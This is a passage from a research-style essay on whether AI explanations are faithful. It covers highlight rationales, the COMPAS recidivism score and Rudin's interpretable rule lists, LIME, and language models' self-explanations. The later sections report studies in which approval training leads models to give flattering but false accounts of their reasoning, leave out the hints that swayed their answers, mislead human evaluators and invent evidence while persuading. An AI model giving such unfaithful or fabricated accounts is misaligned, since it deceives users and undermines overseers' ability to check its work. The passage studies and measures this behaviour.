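A platform's rules define abuse, and a moderator who removed posts for mentioning Islam would be breaking them even if most of the removals turned out to be correct. So it is reasonable to want a model to rely on the same words as a careful moderator. But this is a standard for the model, and an explanation has to be faithful before anyone can use it to check whether the model meets it. If the bank's model decides by postcode, a faithful explanation will not match an experienced loan officer's reasons, and the mismatch shows the bank that its model needs fixing. A researcher who treats the low score as a fault in the explanation will change the explanation instead of the model.

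### Jin and colleagues' objections

*Rethinking AI Explainability and Plausibility* (Jin, Li and Hamarneh, 2023) argues that researchers should not use plausibility to choose or improve explanation methods. Making an unfaithful method more plausible only makes it more misleading. A faithful method can give more human explanations only if the model itself reasons more like a human, which may reduce its accuracy. The small gain in HateXplain suggests that accuracy does not have to fall, at least where people's judgements define the right answer.

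They accept that implausible explanations are hard to understand, but think the remedy is to change the explanation's form, not its content. In their study of a model that grades brain tumours from scans, neurosurgeons preferred heat maps that missed some important regions to heat maps that included unexpected ones. A heat map shows only which parts of the scan influenced the model, so the doctor has to work out why they matter, for example that the highlighted tissue is unusually bright and that bright tissue indicates a severe tumour. The doctor has no such knowledge to draw on when a region is unexpected. An explanation that also described what the model had detected there would be easier to follow, even if no doctor would have given that reason.

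Their other main objection is that optimising for plausibility makes explanations an unreliable sign of whether the model is right. Between people, a reasonable explanation usually accompanies a reasonable decision, so listeners treat one as a sign of the other. But a model optimised for plausibility gives convincing explanations for its wrong answers too. Users who notice this may stop trusting the model altogether, while those who don't will accept its mistakes. A doctor who accepts every recommendation can do no better than the model alone.

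Jin and colleagues would therefore keep the agreement score but use it as an intermediate step. Researchers would check whether plausibility is high when the model is right and low when it is wrong, or whether low plausibility reveals that the model has learned a misleading pattern. They would not seek high plausibility in every case. This tests usefulness better, but it still does not establish faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg's imagined system, which highlights random content words when the model is right and punctuation when it is wrong, would do well on this test.

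### How a faithful highlight can mislead

In ERASER's two-part models, the predictor receives only the highlighted words. DeYoung and colleagues therefore considered the highlights inherently faithful and scored them only for agreement with people. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) showed that such a highlight can be faithful in this sense, agree with what people highlighted, and still mislead.

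Their example is an imaginary review: "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." Suppose that in the training data "Iran" predicts a negative review better than "disappointed" does, and that the selector has learned to imitate human highlights. People would avoid giving "Iran" as a reason, so the selector can base a negative answer on "Iran" but pass only "disappointed" to the predictor, which answers "negative". The predictor received only that word, and a person might well have highlighted it too, yet changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" would make the answer positive.

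Jacovi and Goldberg call this a dominant selector. They call another kind of failure a Trojan explanation, in which the highlight carries the answer in a way that readers would not expect. A selector could highlight the start of the text for positive reviews and the end for negative ones, and the predictor could read the answer from the position without using the words. To test whether this was possible in practice, they trained a separate classifier to guess a model's answer from the positions of its highlighted words alone. For one model on IMDb film reviews, the classifier was right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They acknowledge that this does not prove that the predictor used the positions. The positions may differ for an innocent reason, for instance if negative reviewers tend to put their verdict in a different place from positive ones.

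They also point out that people can highlight their reasons without making worse decisions, whereas two-part models usually lose accuracy. On IMDb, three such models made between 13% and 22% more errors than comparable models that used the whole text.

Jacovi and Goldberg trace these failures to a gap between two things people do with an explanation. People learn from it what caused what (causal attribution), and they also assume a purpose behind it (social attribution). A reader may take a highlight as a summary, chosen before the decision and containing what the model needed to make it, or as evidence, chosen afterwards to support the decision. A two-part model whose selector has learned the task guarantees neither, because the selector may have decided first and then chosen words to produce that decision.

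An explanation has *aligned faithfulness* if it accurately describes the causal steps behind the decision and the model also behaves as readers assume when they see those steps. Adding plausibility to faithfulness would not achieve this, as the Iran review shows. Jacovi and Goldberg also consider pursuing plausibility an ethical mistake, because the reader wants to understand the decision, not to be persuaded that it is right. However, they relied on argument and research on human explanation to work out what readers are likely to assume, and did not test this on users of these models.

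They propose reversing the order. The predictor reads the whole text and decides, the selector then picks out supporting words, and a final check confirms that the predictor gives the same answer from those words alone. The selector can no longer influence the decision, and accuracy does not suffer. The highlight is now presented only as sufficient evidence for the answer. This is an improvement, but a predictor that relied on "Iran" might also answer "negative" when shown only "disappointed", so the highlight could pass the check and still omit the word that mattered most to the decision.

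Many highlights can pass that check, and some are trivial, such as the single word "nice" in a long product review. To find more informative ones, Jacovi and Goldberg ask why the model gave one answer rather than another. In one case, a model had classified a news story about faulty Siemens phones as science and technology instead of business. They found that the model chose business when they removed the headline, and that adding back any one of three fragments of it, "Siemens", "Cell" or "Users", was enough to change the answer.

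## A recidivism score and the simpler model that explains it

A highlight shows which words mattered to a model but not what the model did with them. A surrogate model gives a rule that a reader can follow from the input to the output. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argued that courts, hospitals and lenders should use models simple enough to read directly rather than rely on surrogates, which can never be completely faithful to the models they imitate. Rudin's main example was COMPAS, a score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again.

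### The secret score

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a product of Northpointe, which now trades as equivant. Its 137-item questionnaire covers a defendant's criminal record, work, drug use and family. The software uses some of the answers to score the risk of recidivism, or reoffending, from 1 to 10. Scores of 1 to 4 are low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. Hundreds of jurisdictions use COMPAS, according to *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center* (Severson, 2026). The company has published which factors enter each score but keeps their weights secret.

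Secrecy makes mistakes hard to correct. *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2018) describes the case of Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner who noticed an error in his COMPAS form only after he was denied parole. He could point to the wrong answer but could not show that it had affected his score. Judges don't know how the answers affect the score either. *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2020) recounts that the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges go on using COMPAS as advice, but required reports to include a warning that the company does not disclose how it weighs the factors.

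Even the number of factors is in dispute. Rudin wrote of more than 130. The company, equivant, rejected a similar figure in its *Official Response to Science Advances* (2018), saying that most of the questionnaire assesses a defendant's needs and that the risk assessment has only six inputs. But an input can combine several answers, and Rudin and colleagues later counted up to 26 questions behind the separate score for violent crime.

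### Explaining COMPAS from outside

The news organisation ProPublica obtained two years of scores from Broward County, Florida, through a public records request. Its report *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (2016) fits a logistic regression to the scores of 6,172 defendants. The regression adds up weighted factors such as age, sex, race and the number of earlier offences, and converts the total into the probability of a medium or high score. With the other factors equal, black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get such a score.

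In Rudin's view, ProPublica built a surrogate and mistook its contents for those of COMPAS. Race correlates with age and criminal history in these data, and ProPublica lacked the answers to many of the COMPAS questions. A formula without those answers may give race a large weight as a substitute for them, even if COMPAS never uses race. Flores, Lowenkamp and Bechtel, in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* (2016), also concluded that ProPublica had failed to show that COMPAS was racially biased.

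Part of ProPublica's case does not depend on the formula. Among defendants with no new arrest within two years, COMPAS had rated 45% of the black defendants and 23% of the white defendants medium or high risk. ProPublica could count these errors without a surrogate model, and the disparity matters whether or not the software takes race into account. Rudin and colleagues object that the comparison ignores differences in age and criminal history. Their objection does not change the error counts, but it is a reason to hesitate before calling the disparity unfair.

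Rudin and colleagues then tried to reconstruct part of COMPAS. They worked with the raw score, which the software converts to the 1-to-10 scale. The company's guide for practitioners gives a formula in which each year of age lowers the raw score by a fixed amount. If the formula were right, the lowest raw scores at each age should fall on a straight line, since they belong to people with nothing else to raise their score. Instead they followed a bent line, dropping by 0.056 a year up to about age 33, by 0.032 a year up to 50, and by 0.021 a year after that.

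With the age pattern removed, race barely helped to predict the rest of the score. Adding race reduced the typical error of the most accurate of four methods from 0.520 to 0.506. Rudin and colleagues concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race after accounting for age and criminal history. They also argued that ProPublica wrongly assumed a linear effect of age. That criticism seems overstated, because ProPublica's published table sorts defendants into three age bands, which allows for some nonlinearity. The missing answers are a more serious problem for ProPublica, though Rudin and colleagues had no data on work, education or drug use either.

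The researchers admitted that nobody outside the company could verify their reconstruction of COMPAS. They had found surprisingly little connection between the score and criminal history, which they measured by counting charges. The company replied that COMPAS counts arrests, and when the researchers switched to arrests, a clearer pattern appeared. So even though they knew the dangers of explaining COMPAS from outside, they had probably misjudged one of its main inputs.

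### Three rules as a replacement

Rudin's alternative was a model that anyone can read:

- If the defendant is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
- Otherwise, if the defendant is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

No expert wrote these rules. An algorithm called CORELS found them by searching for the list with the smallest value of

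$$\frac{\text{number of errors}}{n}+\lambda\times\text{number of rules},$$

where $n$ is the number of people in the training data and $\lambda$ is the price of an extra rule. With $\lambda$ at 0.005, a rule earns its place only if it cuts the error rate by at least half a percentage point.

Angelino, Larus-Stone, Rudin and colleagues compared such lists with COMPAS on ProPublica's data in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017), testing on people who were not in the training data. Over ten rounds, the lists were right 66.5% of the time on average and COMPAS 66.0%, each with a standard deviation of almost two percentage points, so the difference is negligible. Neither model is very good, since always predicting "no arrest" would have been right for about 55% of the defendants in ProPublica's main table.

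Like COMPAS, the lists had much higher false positive rates for black defendants than for white ones. Replacing COMPAS with them would not have removed the disparity, but it would have let everyone see which rules produced it. Rudin and colleagues value the rules because people can criticise them, but do not recommend using these particular ones.

Everyone in the test came from one Florida county, so the rules might do worse elsewhere. Equivant complained that the developers of another very simple model had probably built and tested it on the same data, but that objection does not apply directly to these rules.

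The list does not explain why COMPAS rated a defendant high risk, because CORELS learned to predict arrests, not COMPAS scores. Two models can be equally accurate while making different mistakes. With accuracies of 66.5% and 66.0%, the list and COMPAS might agree on nearly every defendant or on only about a third of them.

### Must every explanation be wrong?

Rudin calls a model a black box if people cannot see how it works, either because it is too complicated or because its owner keeps it secret. The argument that any explanation of one must be wrong goes roughly as follows:

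1. Suppose an explanation is completely faithful to what the original model computes.
2. The explanation is then equal to the original model.
3. People could use the explanation and throw the original away.
4. The original was therefore interpretable, and not a black box after all.
5. So any explanation of a real black box must differ from it somewhere.

The steps follow if "equal" means that the explanation carries out the same computation as the model. But surrogates are built only to reproduce the model's outputs, and a simple model can have the same outputs as a complicated one. A bank's network might contain a billion parameters and still give every applicant the same answer as the rule "refuse applicants from these forty postcodes". That rule would be a perfect surrogate, but the network would still be unreadable. The argument therefore also needs the premise that no simple model has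 the same outputs as the black box. This is plausible for many large networks, but someone would have to show it for each one.

Rudin answers that if a simple equivalent exists, the bank should use it. A perfect surrogate makes the black box unnecessary, and an imperfect one sometimes misleads people. This is good advice about which model to use next, but it is less help to an applicant whom the old network has already refused. She needs an explanation of that network, and the forty-postcode rule would give her a useful one even if the bank had since scrapped the network.

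The argument also doesn't rule out explanations that claim less. Rudin uses "explanation" to mean a separate model that is supposed to reproduce most of a black box's behaviour, and a single true statement about the black box doesn't attempt that. Rudin makes one such statement about COMPAS, that the score does not depend on how serious the current charge is. A judge who knew this would read the score quite differently. Rudin and colleagues found a defendant charged with kidnapping who had no earlier crimes and got the lowest possible score.

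COMPAS is an awkward example for the argument because Rudin thinks it is secret rather than complicated, and would be interpretable if the company published it. If she is right, the company already has a perfect explanation, which is the formula itself. The outside explanations went wrong because their makers lacked that formula and many of the inputs, not because a readable model could never match the score.

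Rudin's other objection seems to me the stronger one, and it holds even for a surrogate that makes almost no errors.

Most models of recidivism use age and criminal history but not race. Because these features correlate with race, a surrogate could reproduce a model's outputs fairly well with a rule such as "this person is predicted to be arrested because they are black". The surrogate would have high fidelity but give a false account of the model. Changing only the recorded race would reveal this, because the surrogate's answer would change and the model's would not. Rudin suggests calling such surrogates "summaries of predictions" or "trends", which fairly describes what they show.

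### When a simple model is accurate enough

A simple model can replace a black box if it is equally accurate, even if the two models' outputs differ. Rudin argues that such a model often exists. When data are limited, many different models usually come close to the best accuracy. Rudin calls these models the Rashomon set, and reasons that a large and varied set probably includes a simple one.

There is encouraging evidence that interpretable models can predict as well as black boxes when the data are tables of meaningful facts, such as ages and debts. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition that asked entrants to build a black box and then explain it. Rudin's team submitted an interpretable model instead, which predicted as well as the black boxes and won a prize. Rudin reported that she had never found a high-stakes problem that needed a black box. One proposed law would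 ban black boxes wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. A milder version would only require organisations to report how accurate the interpretable models were.

The case for interpretable models is weaker for text. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024) points out that most companies lack the expertise to build them, and that basic ones like decision trees cannot compete with pre-trained language models. In those cases, people who want an explanation must accept an approximate one or go without.

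### Right nearby, wrong elsewhere

A surrogate has global fidelity if it matches the model on all inputs, and local fidelity if it matches the model on inputs close to the one being explained. LIME, which the ERASER paper compared with attention, aims only for local fidelity. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) accepted that a completely faithful explanation is often impossible unless it describes the whole model, but they thought a meaningful explanation should at least be faithful near the input it explains.

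LIME alters a text by deleting different words each time. When it fits a simple model $g$ to the classifier's outputs, it gives more weight to copies that are closer to the original text $x$. Formally, it chooses the $g$ that attains

$$\min_{g\in G}\ \big[\,L(f,g,\pi_x)+\Omega(g)\,\big].$$

Here $f$ is the classifier, $G$ is the family of simple models that LIME may choose from, and $\Omega(g)$ is a penalty for complexity, such as a limit on the number of words. The term $L$ measures local unfaithfulness:

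$$L(f,g,\pi_x)=\sum_{z,z'}\pi_x(z)\big(f(z)-g(z')\big)^2.$$

Each $z$ is an altered copy of $x$, $z'$ records which words $z$ still contains, and $\pi_x(z)$ is a weight that is larger when $z$ is closer to $x$. The squared term is the gap between the two models' outputs, and the weight means that a gap near $x$ counts more than an equal gap far from it.

An implausible explanation can reveal a real fault in a model. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to explain one answer from a classifier that distinguished posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. The explanation gave weight to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. In the training data, 99% of the posts containing "Posting" were in the atheism class, which suggests that the explanation described the classifier correctly.

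A local explanation can be correct and still mislead, as the function $f(x)=x^2$ shows. At $x=1$ its slope is 2, so the local explanation is the line $2x-1$, and a reader would conclude that raising $x$ raises the output. The line is accurate near $x=1$. At $x=1.1$ it gives 1.2, and the true value is 1.21. But at $x=-1$ it gives −3 when the true value is 1, and the slope there is −2, so raising $x$ lowers the output. The best single straight line over the whole range from −2 to 2 is flat, which would suggest that $x$ makes no difference.

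The reconstructed COMPAS score behaves a little like this. If Rudin and colleagues are right about age, an extra year lowers a 25-year-old's raw score by more than twice as much as a 60-year-old's, so an average of the two effects would be wrong for both people.

### What an average of 90% can hide

Suppose a score rates defendants high risk if they have more than three earlier offences or are under 21, and a surrogate contains only the rule about offences. Of 1,000 defendants, 100 are under 21 and have three earlier offences or fewer. The surrogate agrees with the score on the other 900, so its global fidelity is 90%, but it gives the wrong rating for all of those 100. A 19-year-old with no earlier offences would conclude from the surrogate that he should be rated low risk, although the score rates him high risk because of his age.

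A court that can run both models could compare their answers for each defendant and discard the surrogate's explanation whenever they differ. This would catch all 100 errors, so in this case Rudin goes too far in arguing that if a tenth of the explanations are wrong, nobody can trust any of them or the black box. The young defendants would then get no explanation instead of a false one. But the check would miss the false explanation given to a 19-year-old with five earlier offences. Both models rate him high risk, and the surrogate would attribute this to his offences, although the black box would have given him the same rating with a clean record.

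Local explanations have a similar weakness, because a reader seldom knows how far they extend. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) formalized this problem in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*. They considered all the functions that a model might be, given one of its outputs, and called an explanation informative if it narrows them to a less complex set, which roughly means one less able to fit random noise. They proved that several common kinds of explanation are not informative for broad families of functions. For example, slopes are not informative for the family of all differentiable functions.

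The function $x^2$ helps show why. It has the value 1 and the slope 2 at $x=1$. Someone who knows only this, and that the function is smooth, can say almost nothing about its value at 1.1, because the function might bend sharply in between. If she also knows that the slope never changes by more than 2 per unit, she can conclude that the value at 1.1 is within 0.01 of 1.2, but at $x=-1$ she can conclude only that the value is between −7 and 1.

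Günther and colleagues proved that explanations can become informative when there is a guarantee either that the model is simple enough or that the explanation holds throughout a neighbourhood. A trained model may well be better behaved than the worst function in its family, but a regulator can't rely on this until someone has shown it. Showing it matters more when the explanation comes from an interested party, because people can build surrogates that hide a model's bias.

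### Useful falsehoods

Scientists often explain things with descriptions they know to be false. A physicist may treat a slope as frictionless and still understand why a ball rolls down it. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) applies this idea to black-box models, citing the philosopher Páez on idealizations that aid understanding despite being literally false. The paper also cites an experiment in which radiologists were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding lung lesions when the AI's answers came with heat maps.

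Better diagnoses show that the heat maps were useful, but they do not show that the maps were faithful, as Jacovi and Goldberg argued about user performance in general. Hatherley and colleagues also cite a study in which explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change when its input changed. This result is more relevant, because an explanation has to contain some truth about the model to help people make such predictions. Hatherley and colleagues don't claim that such methods solve the whole problem, and they acknowledge experiments in which explanations made people rely on AI too much.

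The comparison with physics is also limited, because a physicist who ignores friction knows what she has left out and can measure when it starts to matter, while users of a surrogate often can't do either. Oh (2024), in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, therefore defends approximate explanations only if researchers admit their limits and test them. In science, an explanation can suggest a hypothesis that an experiment can then check. Oh explicitly sets aside proprietary systems, so this defence does not cover COMPAS.

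Oh and Jin (2026) argue in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that even a perfectly faithful explanation of a perfectly reliable model supports no more than a hypothesis about the world. Suppose an accurate recidivism model relies on age, and an explanation correctly reports this. This does not show that growing older makes people stop offending, because age might only accompany the real cause, such as finding steady work.

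Idealization is therefore more useful to a scientist than to a defendant. The scientist can use a rough account of the model to decide what to investigate next, and loses little if the idea fails. The defendant wants to know what the model did in his case, and no later experiment will correct a wrong answer for him.

### Testing the interpretable model

Rudin holds that inherently interpretable models provide their own faithful explanations. Jacovi and Goldberg reply that this claim needs to be verified, as researchers found with attention. Madsen and colleagues add that often only part of such a model is readable. For example, some networks answer a question by running a sequence of parts with names like "find" and "filter". A reader can follow the sequence, but each part is itself a black box and may not do what its name suggests.

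One of Rudin's own examples raises the same doubt. A network identifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph, such as the head of a clay-colored sparrow, with parts of training photographs. The similarities do determine its answer, but the network learned what counts as similar during training. A person who sees two matching heads may assume that the network compared their shape when it actually compared their colour. To find out, a researcher would have to alter the colour and see whether the network still matched the heads. The three-rule list needs no such experiment, because the rules are the whole computation and anyone can apply them by hand.

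## Language models that explain their own answers

A court could read the three-rule list directly, but nobody can read a large language model that way. A user can instead ask the model why it gave an answer, and it will reply in clear prose. It writes this explanation the same way it writes everything else, by repeatedly choosing a likely next word given the text so far. The model doesn't receive a record of its original computation to describe. Researchers do provide such a record when they feed one model's activations to a second model trained to describe them in English.

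Language models learn to write fluent explanations during training. Developers first train a model to continue human text, which contains many explanations. They then often use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate the model's responses, a second model called a reward model learns to predict the ratings, and further training makes highly rated responses more likely. Agarwal and colleagues credit both stages for how convincing self-explanations are. Neither stage compares an explanation with what the model computed. An explanation may still be faithful by luck, if the reason that sounds right is also the one that led to the answer. To train a model to explain itself faithfully, developers have to test its explanations against its behaviour and train on the results.

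Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer. Researchers call this text a chain of thought, and models trained to produce it at length reasoning models. It is more likely to be faithful than an explanation written afterwards, because the model's answer can depend on it. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, confirmed that it does. They asked three reasoning models for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, and inserted a sentence into the reasoning that gave a reason to leave out an expected item, such as Einstein. Across 50 such questions, the item normally appeared in more than 99% of lists, but after the insertion it appeared in 7% to 44%, depending on the model and the sentence. The written reasoning therefore affects the answer, but it may omit other things that also do.

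### How approval can favour the false account

Suppose a user asks a multiple-choice chemistry question and adds, "I think it's B." The model would otherwise have chosen C, but it follows the suggestion. If it truthfully explains that the user suggested B, raters score the explanation 0.4 on average, compared with 0.8 if it gives a textbook argument for B. Raters understandably prefer the textbook argument, because it sounds knowledgeable and they cannot see that the suggestion decided the answer.

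Suppose that each round of training multiplies the probability of each explanation by its rating, then rescales the two probabilities to add up to 1. The odds in favour of the textbook argument double every round. If the two explanations start equally likely, their probabilities change as follows.

| Rounds of training | Odds of textbook argument to true account | Share of true accounts |
|---|---|---|
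| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 2 to 1 | 33% |
| 3 | 8 to 1 | 11% |
| 5 | 32 to 1 | 3% |
| 10 | 1,024 to 1 | 0.1% |

Starting with more true accounts only delays this. Even if the model began by giving the true account nine times out of ten, the textbook argument would still become more common than the true account in the fourth round.

Real training is less simple, and developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. With the standard penalty, the best the training can do is reach these odds:

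$$\frac{P(\text{textbook})}{P(\text{true})}=\frac{P_0(\text{textbook})}{P_0(\text{true})}\times e^{(0.8-0.4)/\beta}$$

Here $P_0$ is the original model's probability and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. A stronger penalty reduces the drift away from the true account but never reverses it. If the true account starts at even odds, it ends up in about 27% of responses when $\beta$ is 0.4, and in under 2% when $\beta$ is 0.1.

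If the model learned to ignore suggestions and work out the chemistry, the same textbook argument might become a faithful explanation of its answer. Raters would give the argument 0.8 in either case, so their ratings do not show whether it is faithful. Raters could tell the two cases apart if they knew that the answer changes when the suggestion is removed.

Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, collected pairs of responses in which a cue in the question had led a model to the same answer both times, but only one response described the cue's influence. They had no access to the companies' reward models, so they asked GPT-4o to rate how well each response followed instructions. Excluding ties, GPT-4o rated the response that omitted the cue's influence higher between 63% and 71% of the time, depending on the model that wrote it. Some of the cues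 came with an instruction not to be biased by them, which would count against a response that described this bias, but the preference was also strong for cues without that instruction.

### Evidence of drift

The best-known evidence about approval training concerns answers rather than explanations. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small models on two tasks. In one, the model answered a question about a long passage and argued for its answer, and people had three minutes to judge whether the answer was right. In the other, it wrote a program, and people had ten minutes to judge it. The researchers had found that people mostly tried a few simple cases, so to approximate human judgement they based the reward for programs only on whether a program passed the two easiest tests.

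Training raised human approval by 6.0 or 9.4 percentage points on the questions, depending on the reward model, and by 14.3 points on the programs, but correctness barely improved. People also judged the answers less accurately, and their error rate on the programs rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. The trained models produced arguments with selective or invented evidence, and programs that were harder to read but passed the tests people thought to run.

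Wen and colleagues did not measure this effect in self-explanations, so extending their result to them is an inference. An evaluator can check a model's argument about a passage by reading the passage, but has no way to check the model's account of how it reached its answer. If training can exploit people's mistakes in the easier case, it can probably do so in the harder one.

To test a model's explanations, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025), in *Truthful or Fabricated?*, gave a small Llama model algebra problems along with a "math book" that contained the solution, and told it not to use the solution. To see whether the model used it anyway, they replaced the solution with one to an unrelated problem. The model was right 18.1 percentage points more often with the real solution, but the share of responses that mentioned using the book's solution differed by only 1.6 points between the two conditions.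 In a second task, the model had to choose a pronoun for someone such as a toolmaker without relying on stereotypes about the profession.

The reward models gave high scores to correct answers that did not mention the forbidden solution and lower scores to those that did, much like the 0.8 and 0.4 in the chemistry example. Ferreira and colleagues then sampled ten responses to each question and trained the model to prefer the one with the highest reward over the one with the lowest. After this training, the model depended more on the forbidden information in seven of eight comparisons, while mentions of it grew more slowly or fell. Even without training, picking the highest-scoring of 16 responses raised the share of stereotyped pronouns from 56.7% to 72.4%, while mentions of the profession rose only from 23.3% to 30.3%.

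The researchers also tried telling the reward model whether the answer had depended on the forbidden information, which reduced the misleading explanations. However, they already knew what information to remove. A developer who does not suspect that the profession influences the answer will not think to replace "toolmaker" with "person".

Approval training doesn't always make explanations less faithful. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study in which RLHF improved faithfulness in some settings. Ferreira and colleagues chose tasks where the rewarded answer and the rewarded explanation conflicted. Without that conflict, a false explanation earns no extra reward.

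*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent experiment in which a model is trained to play the prosecutor in historical trials from London's Old Bailey. Its reward is the change in another model's belief that the defendant is guilty. With a juror who started out sceptical, training increased the shift in belief from 0.49 to 0.86 for the smaller of two models. Invented evidence rose from about one claim per trial to more than six. The trained models also became worse at recognising invented claims when asked about them directly. A false statement therefore need not involve anything like lying, and asking the model to check its own work may not help.

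Wei and colleagues could reduce these tactics by penalising them, though this also reduced persuasiveness. But each trial came with a fixed list of evidence against which another model could check every claim, and a self-explanation has no such list. The juror was also a model, and people might be harder or easier to fool. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) cites two 2026 studies, by Palta and colleagues and by Fan and colleagues, which found that people are often persuaded by a model's explanation even when its answer is wrong. Ajwani and colleagues called this "adversarial helpfulness" in 2025.

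### Hints that go unmentioned

The most common test of a self-explanation is to add a hint to a question, see whether the answer changes, and check whether the explanation mentions the hint. Turpin and colleagues introduced it in 2023. For one hint, they arranged earlier example questions so that the correct option was always the first. Models then chose the first option more often, without mentioning the pattern. Agarwal and colleagues illustrate the problem with the sentence "David Silva took a throw-in", which a model had to call plausible or implausible. When the two options swapped places, the model changed both its answer and its account of who takes throw-ins. Its first explanation was that a player like Silva might well take one, and its second was that goalkeepers and defenders take them.

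Reasoning models mention the hints that change their answers more often than other models do, but the rates vary a lot. Chen and colleagues reported in 2025 that when a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Chua and Evans used the hint that a Stanford professor favours a certain option, and DeepSeek-R1 mentioned it 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek's comparable model without reasoning training. When the hint was a black square next to one option, DeepSeek-R1's rate was 25%, and when the user asked "Are you sure?", the rate was close to zero for every model Chua and Evans tested.

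Chua and Evans suggest that training explains the difference. Developers train reasoning models largely on whether the final answer is correct, so training does less to make the reasoning appealing to people, and writing down everything relevant may help the model get the answer right. This explanation is incomplete, because Chen and colleagues found that this kind of training improved faithfulness only modestly before levelling off. When training taught a model to exploit hints for reward, the model mentioned them in its reasoning less than 2% of the time.

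In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran the test on 12 open models and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. Model size made little difference. The type of hint mattered more, with an overall rate of 79.4% for hints presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key, and 35.5% for hints stating that the model had chosen that option in an earlier conversation. Young found a rate of 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, almost double the figure from Chen and colleagues, and attributes this partly to using more explicit hints and a looser standard for what counts as acknowledging them.

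Measured faithfulness also depends on the scoring standard, as Young found by scoring the same responses in two ways. The first method counted a response as faithful if it contained certain phrases, such as a mention of the professor's belief, and sent the rest to a panel of three models. The second asked Claude Sonnet 4 whether the reasoning depended on the hint. For the professor hints, the first method gave a faithfulness rate of 97.3% and the second gave 53.9%. A response can mention a professor and then present its conclusion as independent, so the first figure is weak evidence of faithfulness. A percentage from a hint test is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the wording of the hints and the instructions to the judge.

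The final answer a user sees may be even less informative. Using a rough keyword count, Young found that about 87.5% of the models' reasoning mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. The figures for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B were 93.0% and zero. However, the models only had to select an option, and a short answer that omits the hint is not necessarily a false explanation.

After inserting their sentence about Einstein, Hao and colleagues asked the three models, "Why didn't you mention Einstein in your list?" When the inserted reason was mild, such as that pseudo-scientific groups had misused his name, the models gave it as their reason 14.2%, 35.3% and 70.9% of the time. When the inserted reason was hatred of humans, the rates were 1.0%, 5.1% and 17.9%. Otherwise the models offered respectable reasons, such as wanting a diversity of fields. One would expect this pattern if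 training had rewarded acceptable explanations, though the experiment did not vary the training. The true rates may be somewhat higher, because the researchers apparently asked the question after every list, including those that still contained the item.

### Do explanations help to predict the next answer?

Hint tests work only when models follow the hints, and newer models do so less often. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes testing whether reading a model's explanation makes someone better at predicting the model's answers to related questions, as it should if the explanation reveals how the model decides.

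They took questions from seven datasets, on subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. In one, a model reads a short description of a patient, says whether the patient has heart disease, and explains why. The researchers then pick another patient from the same data who differs in at most two features, perhaps age and cholesterol. A second model, the predictor, sees the first patient, the answer and the new patient, and guesses what the first model will answer this time. It guesses once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

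$$\text{NSG}=\frac{\text{accuracy with explanation}-\text{accuracy without}}{1-\text{accuracy without}}$$

NSG stands for normalized simulatability gain. If a predictor is right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the explanation has removed 9 of the 30 percentage points of error, and the NSG is 30%. A negative score means the explanation made the predictions worse.

Across 7,000 pairs of questions and five predictors, the 18 models had NSGs between 11.0% and 36.5%, equivalent to gains of 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points in raw accuracy. A perfect score was not possible, partly because models do not always give the same answer to the same question. For Qwen3-32B, which scored 35.6%, Mayne and colleagues estimated that the highest possible score was 77.8%. Scores also varied widely by subject, averaging 42.8% for diabetes and 6.0% for moral dilemmas.

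Depending on the model, about 6% to 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong guess. In one dilemma, a car could continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that when the numbers were equal, it followed the principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women were swapped, it chose to swerve and kill the men, contrary to that principle. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same. This resembles the loan applications in which Claude Sonnet 4 cited the same debt ratio for opposite decisions. On the income data, though, changes in race or sex were no more likely than other changes to make an explanation misleading. Changes in education and occupation were more likely to do so, perhaps because their influence is harder to put into words.

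### Whether prediction amounts to faithfulness

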